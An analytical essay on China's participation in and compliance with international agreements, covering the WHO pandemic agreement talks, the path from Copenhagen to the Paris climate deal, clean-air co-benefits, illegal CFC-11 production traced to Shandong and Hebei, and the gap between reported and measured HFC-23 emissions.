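The World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025, also by consensus. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans, which was one of the demands of China and others. At the same meeting China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, while the United States was preparing to leave the organisation. Supporting the agreement thus gave China a chance to look responsible without accepting intrusive inspections.

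No country can yet sign the pandemic agreement. Governments must first finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, under which countries would share dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences in return for vaccines, tests and medicines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of their output available to WHO during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that.

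The annex is meant to compensate countries for sharing samples, which is something like a side payment. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries fear that anonymity would leave them no way to hold a company to its promises. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that they proposed another year of talks.

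Negotiators have not settled what a government must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). They also disagree about laboratories, databases and which pathogens the system should cover. In November they brought in a French diplomat with experience of the earlier negotiations to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month's session ended without a final text, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

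In the earlier talks, China said that pathogen sharing should follow national law and existing international rules on sharing the benefits of biological material. Its position was close to that of other developing countries, but its interests are more mixed. New viruses may emerge in China, so it could claim benefits for sharing them. It also has large vaccine companies, which would have to supply doses if they took part. Free vaccines are therefore probably a weaker incentive for China than for a country that cannot make its own.

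### Can disease separate the explanations?

Disease is a poor test of why China joins agreements, because the shared threat and China's domestic interest overlap so much. About two-thirds of the world's SARS patients were in mainland China, so s, the share of the avoided harm that would have fallen on China, is unusually large in the earlier condition for joining. China's leaders would have wanted to stop the next SARS whether they cared only about Chinese patients or also about the rest of the world.

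China's compliance is more informative, because some measures help China much more than others.

| Measure | Value to China alone | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, laboratories and surveillance | High | Invested heavily after 2003 |
| Early warning to its own public | High | Late in 2003 and 2020 |
| Prompt notice and genetic sequences for other countries | Some | Fast in 2013, uneven in 2020 |
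| Raw data on COVID-19's origins for foreign investigators | Low | Withheld much of it |

China's investment in surveillance and its refusal to share data on origins fit the domestic explanation. The late warnings to the Chinese public do not, because prompt warnings would have brought the greatest public-health gain. They show that a national interest in health may not determine what officials do when disclosure threatens their careers or the Party's standing. If those political motives also counted as domestic interests, the explanation would fit both concealment and openness and could no longer predict which would occur.

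The evidence that China cooperated because it recognized a shared threat is not much stronger. The best example is the H7N9 outbreak, when China quickly gave other countries useful information despite heavy losses to its poultry industry. But China also needed to control the virus at home and wanted to avoid another scandal like SARS. If leaders had cooperated mainly because they saw pandemics as a common danger, they should have continued to share data after COVID-19 had spread around the world. Instead, the government withheld much of the data, which by then threatened its reputation.

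An epidemic that began abroad and posed little danger to China would be a better test. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa came close to meeting those conditions. China sent more than 1,000 health workers and about $120 million in aid, which is hard to explain by benefits to public health at home. But no treaty required it to help, and it had for decades been using medical aid to improve its relations with African governments.

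## From refusal at Copenhagen to agreement in Paris, 2009 to 2015

Climate change is a better test of the domestic explanation than disease. Carbon dioxide from a Chinese power station warms the whole world, while much of the soot from the same chimney stays in China's air. A government that cared only about the soot might still cut some carbon dioxide as a side effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
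| December 2009 | China resists binding commitments at the Copenhagen climate summit |
| January 2013 | Severe smog covers Beijing |
| September 2013 | The State Council issues a five-year plan against air pollution |
| November 2014 | China and the United States announce climate targets together |
| June 2015 | China submits its national climate pledge |
| December 2015 | Governments, including China's, adopt the Paris Agreement |

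The smog and the clean-air plan came before the promises, which fits the domestic explanation. But China had agreed at Durban in December 2011, more than a year before the smog, to negotiate a new deal with legal force that would apply to every country. The smog therefore cannot explain why China entered the talks that led to Paris, though it may explain what China offered in them.

### What China refused at Copenhagen

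*China's Copenhagen paradox* (Browne, 2010) recounts that President Hu Jintao promised the United Nations in September 2009 that China would make a "notable" cut in carbon intensity by 2020. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output. Before the Copenhagen summit, the government set its own target, a cut of 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level.

Emissions can keep rising under an intensity target. If the economy grows by 7 per cent in a year and intensity falls by 4 per cent, emissions rise by almost 3 per cent.

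Brookings' *Climate change and China's global responsibilities* lists three Chinese aims at the Copenhagen summit. Beijing wanted to keep the structure of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only industrialised countries' emissions. It also wanted to avoid any legally binding international commitment and to escape blame if the summit failed.

Growth was an obvious reason for the second aim. Project Syndicate's *Two Cheers for China's Climate Obstruction* (2010), an opinion article, called the refusal inevitable because China would do nothing that might slow the growth lifting its people out of poverty. But growth does not fully explain the refusal, because China accepted a binding target under its own law. The national legislature approved a five-year plan that included the first phase of the intensity cut, according to the Center for American Progress (2012). The United States would accept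 smaller cuts from developing countries, but not promises that were less binding internationally than its own. China was therefore also defending its control over the target.

The dispute over verification supports the same conclusion. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, described Western press reports that Premier Wen Jiabao refused to join a meeting with President Barack Obama because the United States insisted on international checks of China's emission cuts.

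Chinese negotiators even resisted a long-term target that would have applied only to rich countries, perhaps because combining it with a global target would have implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emit 50 units and that all of them agree to halve the world total. If rich countries cut their emissions by 80 per cent, to 10 units, developing countries can emit only 40 units, a 20 per cent cut, however much their economies have grown.

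China failed to avoid the blame. Ed Miliband, Britain's climate secretary, accused it of trying to "hijack" the summit's final text, the Copenhagen Accord. An angry account in the New Statesman mainly blamed China for the lack of long-term targets and a binding framework. The accord left governments to list voluntary pledges, and China listed the intensity target it had already chosen.

### The smog and the plan against it

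On 12 January 2013, Beijing's air contained more than 700 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across that can travel deep into the lungs (Envirotec's *Human-caused climate change played limited role in Beijing 2013 'airpocalypse'*, 2019). China's national standard was an annual average of 35 micrograms. Airports closed, and thousands of people went to hospital. At one point Beijing Children's Hospital was treating more than 7,000 patients a day (Quartz's *2013 will be remembered as the year that deadly suffocating smog consumed China*). In December smog covered 25 of China's 31 provinces and municipalities, and the year's smog was the worst since 1961, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Beijing Addresses Its Air Pollution Problem*.

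Schwabe and Hassler (2016), in *The impact of periodic air pollution peaks in Beijing on air quality governance in China*, found that the January smog set off lively reporting and public debate, and led the central government to take unusually ambitious measures. The State Council's plan of September 2013 ran to 2017. According to *China's environmental solutions*, under this plan and its successor the authorities closed small, dirty factories and outdated plants, promoted gas for household cooking and heating, and tightened emission standards.

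The plan was not intended as climate policy. A Northwestern University study, reported by Envirotec, concluded that human-caused climate change had played only a minor part in the stagnant weather that trapped the smog. Cleaner air therefore counts as a co-benefit rather than as protection from climate change.

Burning coal contributes to both smog and climate change. Coal consists mostly of carbon, which becomes carbon dioxide when it burns. The fire also releases soot and ash, along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form additional fine particles in the air. If a city burns less coal, by switching to wind power or using less energy, it emits less of all of these.

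### The joint announcement and the pledge

Xi Jinping and Obama announced their climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and intended to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by that year. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China had never before agreed to peak its carbon dioxide emissions, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014).

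Lan reports in *中国积极应对气候变化 节能减排取得积极成效* that in June 2015 China put both of its targets into its national climate pledge and added two more. By 2030 it would cut carbon intensity by 60 to 65 per cent from the 2005 level and increase the volume of timber in its forests by about 4.5 billion cubic metres.

The best evidence of the government's reasons is an interview Xie Zhenhua gave Caixin magazine a few weeks after the announcement. Xie was deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, where he ran climate policy. According to a summary in *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), he said that pressure at home had mattered more than foreign demands.

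Xie said that China's economy relied too heavily on natural resources and that climate targets would help force reforms it needed anyway. He also said that smog had made the public more aware of environmental problems, which had led the government to promise more and speed up reform.

Xie said China and the United States had worked out their targets independently and had not bargained over them. He had a motive to play down foreign influence. Most Chinese media opposed outside pressure for tougher targets, so an official defending a target would want to present it as China's own. But the way the government chose the date supports his account. Several Chinese research institutes estimated when emissions would peak, and their answers ranged from 2025 to 2035, or 2040 if the government took no special measures. The central government combined the studies and settled on 2030.

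The White House offered a similar explanation. It expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of the country's economic reforms, its plans against air pollution and Xi's call for an "energy revolution". American officials were not neutral either, since they wanted the deal to look credible, but the policies they cited already existed.

### How much did China give up?

American reaction was lukewarm. Cartillier (2014) reported in *US and China announce 'historic' climate accord* that some commentators dismissed the announcement as a restatement of targets Beijing had already published, while Republicans called the pact a job-killer. China's existing progress strengthens the sceptics' case. By 2013 its carbon intensity had fallen 28.56 per cent below its 2005 level, according to figures Xie gave at a State Council Information Office press conference (2014).

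| Period | Total cut from the 2005 level | Average fall in intensity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2020, as pledged in 2009 | 40 to 45% | 3.3 to 3.9% |
| 2005 to 2013, as achieved | 28.56% | 4.1% |
| 2013 to 2030, as needed to meet the 2015 pledge | 60 to 65% | 3.4 to 4.1% |

The last column uses compound arithmetic. To meet even the upper end of the new pledge, China only had to keep up the pace of the previous eight years. The other targets were not much more demanding. The non-fossil share of energy had risen by 4.4 percentage points between 2005 and 2014, about 0.49 points a year, to reach 11.2 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent by 2030 required 0.55 points a year. Forest volume had already grown by 2.19 billion cubic metres, almost half of the promised total, with 16 of the 25 years left.

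The promise that emissions would peak was new, and it became easier to make as growth slowed. Emissions fall once intensity declines faster than the economy grows. If intensity falls by 4 per cent a year, emissions rise when the economy grows by 7 per cent but dip slightly when it grows by 4 per cent. Xie expected the restructuring to slow China's growth. The pledge also set no limit on how high emissions could climb before the peak, and Xie defended the word "around" in the target date as realistic.

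However, keeping up that pace for 17 more years would become harder once the cheapest savings were gone. The White House estimated that China would have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than the capacity of all its coal-fired power stations at the time. Some Chinese experts thought the commitments too demanding. The pledge therefore required real effort, but mostly to continue work that China had already begun.

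Outsiders also had trouble checking China's figures. A month before the Paris agreement, a report revealed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had disclosed (Pew Research Center's *Most days, air quality in Beijing is unhealthy or worse*). Such a revision makes an intensity target easier to meet if it raises the base-year figure by more than the later figures, and harder if it raises it by less. The discrepancy also shows why the United States had wanted verification.

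### What the models say about clean air and carbon

China's interest in clean air could support promises well beyond the 2015 pledge if clean air required deep cuts in coal. Xing, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in *The quest for improved air quality*, starting from a national goal that every Chinese city should have an annual average of no more than 35 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre by 2035.

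Their method fed the results of each model into the next. An energy model simulated how much coal, oil and gas each of China's 31 provinces would burn, in five-year steps, given assumptions about population, growth and policy. The researchers multiplied fuel use by emission factors, which give the pollution released per unit of energy and depend on a plant's equipment. An air-quality model then simulated how weather would spread the pollutants, on a grid of 27-kilometre squares, to calculate the concentration of particles in each city. A health model used those concentrations, along with indoor exposure from household stoves, to estimate premature deaths.

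Xing and colleagues compared three scenarios for 2035. In the table, "filters" means all end-of-pipe equipment, which removes pollutants from exhaust after the fuel has burned.

| | Cities above the limit, out of 338 | Carbon dioxide compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 258 | – |
| 2035: Paris pledge, existing rules on filters | 81 | 10% higher |
| 2035: Paris pledge, strictest feasible filters | 21 | 11% higher |
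| 2035: strictest filters, less coal and less energy | 5 | 14% lower |

Wind-blown dust accounts for most of the pollution in the last five cities, all in the west. The low-carbon measures in the final row cut emissions from 11.3 to 8.8 billion tonnes, 22 per cent below the Paris pledge. This case has an air-quality goal but no separate climate goal.

Xing and colleagues estimated that the extra measures would prevent about 158,000 premature deaths a year from fine particles and 12,000 from ground-level ozone. They valued each life at 5.24 million yuan, which gives a total of about 890 billion yuan a year, and reported that this was more than eight times the cost. But they also gave the cost as $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would come to about 264 billion yuan at their exchange rate. The gains would then be between three and four times the cost. On either figure, the health gains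 exceed the cost, even without counting any benefit to the climate.

But the table also shows how far China could clean its air without cutting carbon. With the Paris pledge and the strictest filters, the average concentration across the 338 cities falls from 49.6 to 21.7 micrograms, while carbon dioxide rises. Adding the extra low-carbon measures lowers the concentration to 18.4, so on these figures China gets about nine-tenths of the improvement without them. The extra measures matter mainly for the cities in Hebei, Henan and Shandong that would otherwise remain above the limit, where about 93 million people live.

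*Pathways of China's PM2.5 air quality 2015–2060 in the context of carbon neutrality*, another modelling study, suggests a weaker link. It finds that China could meet the 35-microgram standard by 2030 by fulfilling its Paris pledge and continuing its existing air-pollution policies. If so, the standard by itself gives China little reason to go beyond the pledge. Only a much stricter standard, such as the World Health Organization's guideline of 10 micrograms, would probably require deep cuts in carbon emissions.

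Neither study shows what motivated China's leaders in 2015. Xing and colleagues published five years after Paris, and they date the strategy behind the 2035 goal to 2020. Their model describes gains available to a government willing to pursue them. A similar calculation that officials had read before choosing the pledge would be evidence of motive, but the studies Xie described estimated when emissions would peak, not the gains from cutting them.

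### Where the link breaks

Filters are the simplest way to clean the air without cutting carbon emissions. They can remove up to 99 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust, but none of the carbon dioxide. They also use electricity, so the station burns slightly more coal. By the end of 2017, more than 95 per cent of China's coal-fired power stations had equipment to remove sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, according to *The spatiotemporal characteristics of the air pollutants in China from 2015 to 2019*.

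Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Co-benefits of CO2 emission reduction from China's clean air actions between 2013-2020*, estimated the effect of the measures China took. Average fine-particle levels in 74 major cities fell from 72 micrograms per cubic metre to 34. Closing old plants, replacing small boilers and moving households off coal cut carbon dioxide emissions by 2.66 billion tonnes over the eight years, while pollution filters added 0.23 billion. The net saving of 2.43 billion tonnes was 3.1 per cent of China's emissions in the period, and total emissions still rose.

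These measures cost about $96 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they saved, compared with $11 to $12 for renewable energy, so a government that only wanted to cut carbon would have started with cheaper options. Cleaner air could still justify the cost, which supports the view that the government mainly wanted cleaner air.

Gas made from coal is a harder case because it can reduce air pollution while raising carbon dioxide emissions. Plants in western China turn coal into synthetic natural gas, remove the sulphur and pipe the gas to cities in the east. The gas burns cleanly, but making it takes so much coal and energy that the whole process emits more carbon dioxide than burning the coal directly. *Air quality, health, and climate implications of China's synthetic natural gas development* (Qin, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) calculated what would happen if China used 57 billion cubic metres of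 this gas in 2020 to replace coal in one sector at a time.

| Where the gas replaces coal | Premature deaths avoided per year | Change in carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | About 32,000 | Up 28 million tonnes |
| Industry | 3,100 | Up about three times as much |
| Power stations | 560 | Up about five times as much |

Using the gas in homes gives the best results because household stoves burn coal inefficiently and without filters. The same amount of ordinary natural gas in homes would have given the same health benefits and cut carbon dioxide by 214 million tonnes, but China did not have enough of its own. By the end of 2014, it was importing 30 per cent of its gas.

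Beijing offers a small example of how a city could improve its own air by moving coal use, and the emissions, to another region. To stay within a coal cap adopted to reduce smog, the city arranged to buy four billion cubic metres of synthetic gas a year from a plant in Inner Mongolia. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that this would raise net carbon dioxide emissions by about 3.77 million tonnes a year (Greenpeace Unearthed's *China's planned coal-to-gas plants to emit over one billion tons of CO2* (2014)).

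The government later reduced its plans for synthetic gas several times, so the full 57 billion cubic metres was never a good forecast. Qin and colleagues attribute the changes to concerns about pollution, local economies, water, energy security and the climate. Still, officials had seriously considered a large programme that would have made the air cleaner but harmed the climate, so smog alone did not commit them to low-carbon energy.

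### Other reasons for the change

Energy security doesn't explain the change well either. Wind and solar power reduce the need for imported fuel, but so does gas made from Chinese coal. A government that worried only about imports could have chosen either.

Policy on wind and solar power fits the timing better. China had promoted renewable energy under a 2005 law, and its wind industry kept growing after the market for Kyoto credits collapsed. Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015) reports that by 2014 low-carbon sources were meeting more than half of the country's new energy needs, and that coal use fell that year for the first time. Shi and colleagues estimate that China's emissions from 2013 to 2020 would have been 3.78 billion tonnes higher if coal and other thermal plants had generated the electricity that came from additional renewables. That saving is larger than the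 one from the clean-air measures, and the researchers do not attribute it to the fight against smog. An established industry made the 20 per cent target easier to offer, but it also gave China less reason to put the target into an international agreement, because the country could keep building turbines without one.

The blame after Copenhagen gave China a reason to agree in Paris. China had tried and failed to avoid criticism in 2009, and six years later it was winning praise. In *A climate for change*, Li calls this a move from "zero to hero". But reputation explains the timing less well, since the criticism was fiercest in the winter of 2009 and China waited five years to promise that its emissions would peak. It also doesn't explain China's conduct in the last week of the Paris talks. Negotiators accused China of trying to weaken the text in the same week that Beijing declared its first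 red alert for smog, closing schools and halting construction. China did not give way on every point, despite the bad air and the risk of renewed blame.

American diplomacy had more influence on when and how China made its promise than on how much China promised. The White House described months of talks before the announcement. Xie said the two countries' top leaders had followed the issue personally and pushed for progress (ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*). China announced its target many months earlier than other governments had expected, alongside a promise from the United States, the world's largest developed economy.

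In return, the United States accepted the inclusion in the joint text of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every country must act but richer ones must do more. Experts at China's National Centre for Climate Strategy, a government research body, considered this a huge gain and more important than the numbers. The concession was diplomatic and involved no payment. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, had ruled out public money for China at Copenhagen, and the 2014 deal provided for equal contributions to a joint carbon-storage project. Side payments, which had been decisive in the ozone talks, therefore explain little here.

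Climate science could have persuaded the leaders that the threat to China was worse than they had thought. In the Chinese text of the joint announcement (reproduced in Huanqiu's *中美气候变化联合声明*, 2014), the two governments call climate change the greatest threat facing humanity and warn of harm to food production and coastal cities. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta had used rising seas as their example of how a new perception of risk might change China's policy. But a summit statement is weak evidence of what leaders believe. Qi Ye, a Chinese professor interviewed by Carbon Brief, recalled that people in China had at first seen climate change largely as a scientific issue, with little government intervention, so knowing the science had not been enough to change policy. The leaders may have taken the science more seriously after 2013, but there is no internal assessment from those years to show it.

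### A treaty that China could accept

The agreement on offer had also changed. *After Copenhagen* (Dadush, Eidelman and Smith 2009), published days after the summit, warned against insisting on internationally negotiated binding targets. The Paris Agreement largely avoided them. It requires each country to submit a pledge and report on its progress, but each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

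| Issue | China's position in 2009 | Outcome in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets China's target | China | China |
| Legal force of the target | Voluntary abroad, binding at home | Much the same |
| Division between rich and developing countries | Keep Kyoto's strict division | One agreement for all, with richer countries expected to lead |
| Checks by outsiders | Resisted | Regular reports and expert review, without penalties |
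| Content of the target | A cut in intensity | A larger cut in intensity and a peak in emissions |

China kept control over its own target, which was what it had wanted most. It made concessions on the Kyoto division between developed and developing countries and on outside review, although the agreement requires reviewers to respect national sovereignty and gives developing countries some flexibility. These concessions are the strongest argument against the view that China gave up nothing.

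Between 2009 and 2015, joining became less demanding and the domestic gains from burning less coal rose. Either change might have been enough to bring China in, and comparing the two treaties helps to separate their effects. China had already listed a voluntary target under the Copenhagen Accord, before the smog, so it would probably have accepted an agreement like Paris in 2009, with a weaker pledge. It is much less likely that China would have accepted a binding, negotiated cap in 2015, however bad the air was. Xie was still defending the loose wording "around 2030", and the government's experts still cared more about the principle of different responsibilities than about the numbers.

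On this reading, the treaty's design explains why China could join, and changes at home explain why it could promise that its emissions would peak. This supports the weak domestic explanation's claim about how much China promises. It gives less support to the claim about when China joins, because China entered the negotiations before the smog and the terms changed during the talks.

China's clean-air plan, like the scrubbers that lowered the cost of complying with the mercury treaty, was going ahead with or without an agreement, so cleaner air was also not a gain from joining. Watt (2015), in *China's efforts on climate deal partly down to its pollution*, quotes an observer who thought the environment had become more important to the government because it had become more important to the public. Public concern gave officials a reason to burn less coal, and by 2015 they could promise other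 countries much of what they already intended to do at home.

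## Ozone and climate promises after joining, 2012 to 2026

By 2012 China had officially ended CFC production, and in 2015 it promised in Paris that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak. Domestic gains may help explain why it joined both agreements, but they can keep China to its promises only if the people who have to change their behavior share in them. A foam maker in Shandong province gets nothing from China's reputation at the United Nations, and a provincial governor may want a coal plant that the national target makes unnecessary.

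### A slowdown that nobody expected

Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The ozone treaty's members had agreed to stop making CFCs by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but that stock was shrinking, so scientists expected the concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast.

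They estimated emissions from the balance between the gas that enters the atmosphere and the gas that breaks down there:

E = ΔB + B/τ

E is a year's emissions, B is the amount of the gas already in the air, ΔB is the change in that amount over the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, taken to be 57.5 years. If the air holds 5,750 units, it loses 100 of them in a year. If the total falls by 45, emissions that year must have been 55 units. If it falls by only 30, they must have been 70.

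On the real measurements, the world emitted 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2002 and 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes, with a margin of 5,000 either way. (The margins here and below are one standard deviation where the researchers specify them, so the true figure has roughly a one in three chance of lying outside.)

This calculation assumes that the upper atmosphere keeps destroying the gas at the same rate and that air circulates as before. Montzka and colleagues therefore ran three-dimensional simulations with the actual weather of those years. Changes in circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50 per cent, and the simulations reproduced this only when northern emissions rose.

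Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from Asia. After 2012, autumn samples that were rich in CFC-11 were also rich in HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Before then, the concentrations had not risen and fallen together. Leaks from old products were an unlikely source, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. The remaining explanation was new production that somebody was hiding from the treaty's secretariat.

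### Tracing the gas to Shandong and Hebei

Hawaii is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. These stations usually record a low background level, with spikes when the wind brings polluted air. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, published by Dialogue Earth, describes their method.

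The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked back from the readings to the sources. For each reading, a model calculated how much a tonne emitted in each area would have added to it. The researchers then adjusted a map of emissions until the simulated readings matched the measured ones as closely as possible.

Suppose the wind came from Shandong one day, and every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there would have raised the reading by 1.5 parts per trillion. A spike of 6 parts per trillion would then suggest emissions of 4,000 tonnes a year. One day's weather data could easily be wrong, so the method needs years of readings, and the researchers compared the results of several separate models.

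They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei. The margin is wide, but zero is still more than two standard deviations below the estimate. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the region accounted for 40 to 60 per cent or more of the global rise. The stations receive little air from western China, so the rest could have come from there or from other countries.

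### Why foam makers used it, and why they stopped

The agency, a campaign group, had sent investigators to China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in the foam industry. Manufacturers used it because, as Weiss and Wallace noted, they found the legal substitute more expensive and less effective. The ozone treaty may have widened the price difference by restricting HCFC-141b, a common substitute that also harms the ozone layer. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 and cut it by 10 per cent by 2015. The rise in CFC-11 began at about the same time, though the timing alone cannot show that scarcer substitutes caused it.

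Like the customers of small foam makers in the 1990s, these manufacturers' customers had little reason to ask which gas was used to make the foam, so a manufacturer gained nothing from obeying the law except avoiding trouble with inspectors.

The government had no obvious interest in protecting the illegal producers. Their CFC-11 undercut Chinese companies that made legal substitutes, and it embarrassed China, which had received money and praise for giving up CFCs. After the discovery, the authorities found and closed some illegal factories. By 2019 eastern China's annual emissions had fallen by 10,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below the level before the rise. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that reductions in eastern China probably accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall.

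The finding by Montzka and his colleagues may not fully explain the drop in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell one to two years earlier, as did emissions of CFC-12, which the same process can release. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, while the finding was published in May 2018. Some producers may have heard about it early, since Montzka had discussed the uneven decline at scientific meetings in 2016. The campaign against smog may also have unintentionally closed some of them. The clean-air plan that ran to 2017 shut small, dirty factories, and Hebei and Shandong had some of the country's worst air.

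If smog inspections did close CFC-11 plants, China's effort to clean its own air helped it comply with a treaty that offers almost no domestic co-benefits. Nobody has matched the list of closed factories to the fall in emissions, so we don't know how much each of the two campaigns contributed. The early response probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But foam and equipment in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and much of it will leak out over the coming decades.

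### The chemical industry and the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-depleting substances in air conditioners, refrigerators and foam. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat. China's HFC emissions rose from the equivalent of 7.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China’s HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*.

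Chinese chemical companies had reasons to resist limits on HFCs, since they had only recently invested in HFC plants and foreign companies held important patents on the refrigerants that would replace them. The Ministry of Chemical Industry had raised a similar objection to the original ozone treaty. For years Chinese negotiators argued that HFCs belonged in the climate talks, where developing countries had no binding limits. China's position began to change in June 2013, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed to work on reducing HFCs. In October 2016 the ozone treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases them down.

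The terms gave Chinese producers time, requiring China to freeze its production and use of HFCs in 2024 and cut them by 10 per cent by 2029 and 80 per cent by 2045. The baseline combines average HFC use from 2020 to 2022 with an allowance for older chemicals. As with the CFC freeze of 1999, a country that produced more in the baseline years got a higher limit. Chinese companies competed hard for sales in those years because they expected the government to share out quotas according to past output.

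The quotas later protected the companies that held them from new competitors and supported their prices. This gave an industry that had opposed the limits a reason to defend them. It is a domestic gain but not strictly a co-benefit, because without global warming there would be no reason to ration HFCs.

China ratified the amendment in June 2021, and it took effect there that September, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*. Foreign offers and threats were weaker motives than they had been in 1991. The Multilateral Fund would help pay for conversion, but the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment would not start until 2033. China also did not wait for the United States, which ratified more than a year later. Xi had announced the decision at a climate meeting with the leaders of France and Germany, which suggests reputation influenced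 the timing. By then the industry was in the second baseline year and could expect a generous limit, so the promise would cost it little.

### HFC-23, a gas that nobody profits from destroying

One part of the amendment, on HFC-23, applied at once. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that factories also use as a raw material for plastics such as non-stick coatings. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that incinerators can destroy 99 per cent or more of it. The cost is small for the warming avoided.

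Destroying HFC-23 doesn't improve local air quality and usually earns the factory nothing. It is therefore a good test of whether China complies with a cheap obligation that brings hardly any domestic gain.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, subject to outside audits. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, compared emissions measured in the atmosphere with those expected from countries' reports. From 1995 to 2014, the two differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, plus or minus 1,000.

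The European Union, the main market, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. For several years China replaced them with government subsidies for destroying the gas, and a few developing countries, including China, reported destroying much more of it than before. According to these reports, world emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Measurements in the atmosphere showed that they rose instead, reaching a record of about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019. The gap between reported and measured emissions had grown from almost nothing to 15,000 tonnes in about five years.

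In September 2021, when the Kigali Amendment took effect in China, the environment ministry banned factories from venting HFC-23. According to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, a factory must install storage or take other precautions, and must pause production if neither its destruction equipment nor its storage is working. The measurements below are from the scientific panel, and China's reports are from *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the ozone treaty's technology panel (TEAP).

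| Year | Eastern China, measured (tonnes) | All of China, reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,000 ± 700 | 48 |
| 2021 | 4,600 ± 500 | 1,090 |
| 2022 | 4,900 ± 700 | 637 |
| 2023 | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 |
| 2024 | – | 938 |

Eastern China had emitted about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, so most of the improvement came before the ban. Emissions then levelled off or rose slightly. Measured and reported emissions for 2023 differ by 4,700 tonnes, equivalent in warming effect to about 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Chinese scientists have found much the same thing, with readings from a research institute in Guangzhou giving 6,700 tonnes a year for eastern China between mid-2021 and mid-2023, though with a margin of error of 3,100 tonnes.

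The two columns are not fully comparable, because China's figures include only by-product gas from certain chemical plants, while the air contains HFC-23 from every source. But TEAP estimated that all other known industrial sources worldwide emit 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year, too little to explain the global gap. World emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2024, of which about 10,000 remained unexplained. The panel questioned whether countries' reports include every source.

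China is responsible for only part of the global gap. Its eastern provinces accounted for 40 per cent of it in 2023, plus or minus 10 percentage points. India reported no emissions from its five plants, but scientists have had no suitable measurements to check this since 2019. They also lack suitable measurements to check what Russia and the United States report.

China has also destroyed much of the gas, of which it generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023. If the 5,600 tonnes of emissions measured over eastern China all came from the reporting plants, those plants released 29 per cent of that total, while official figures imply less than 5 per cent. Including emissions from the rest of China would raise the 29 per cent estimate, and excluding any from sources other than these plants would lower it.

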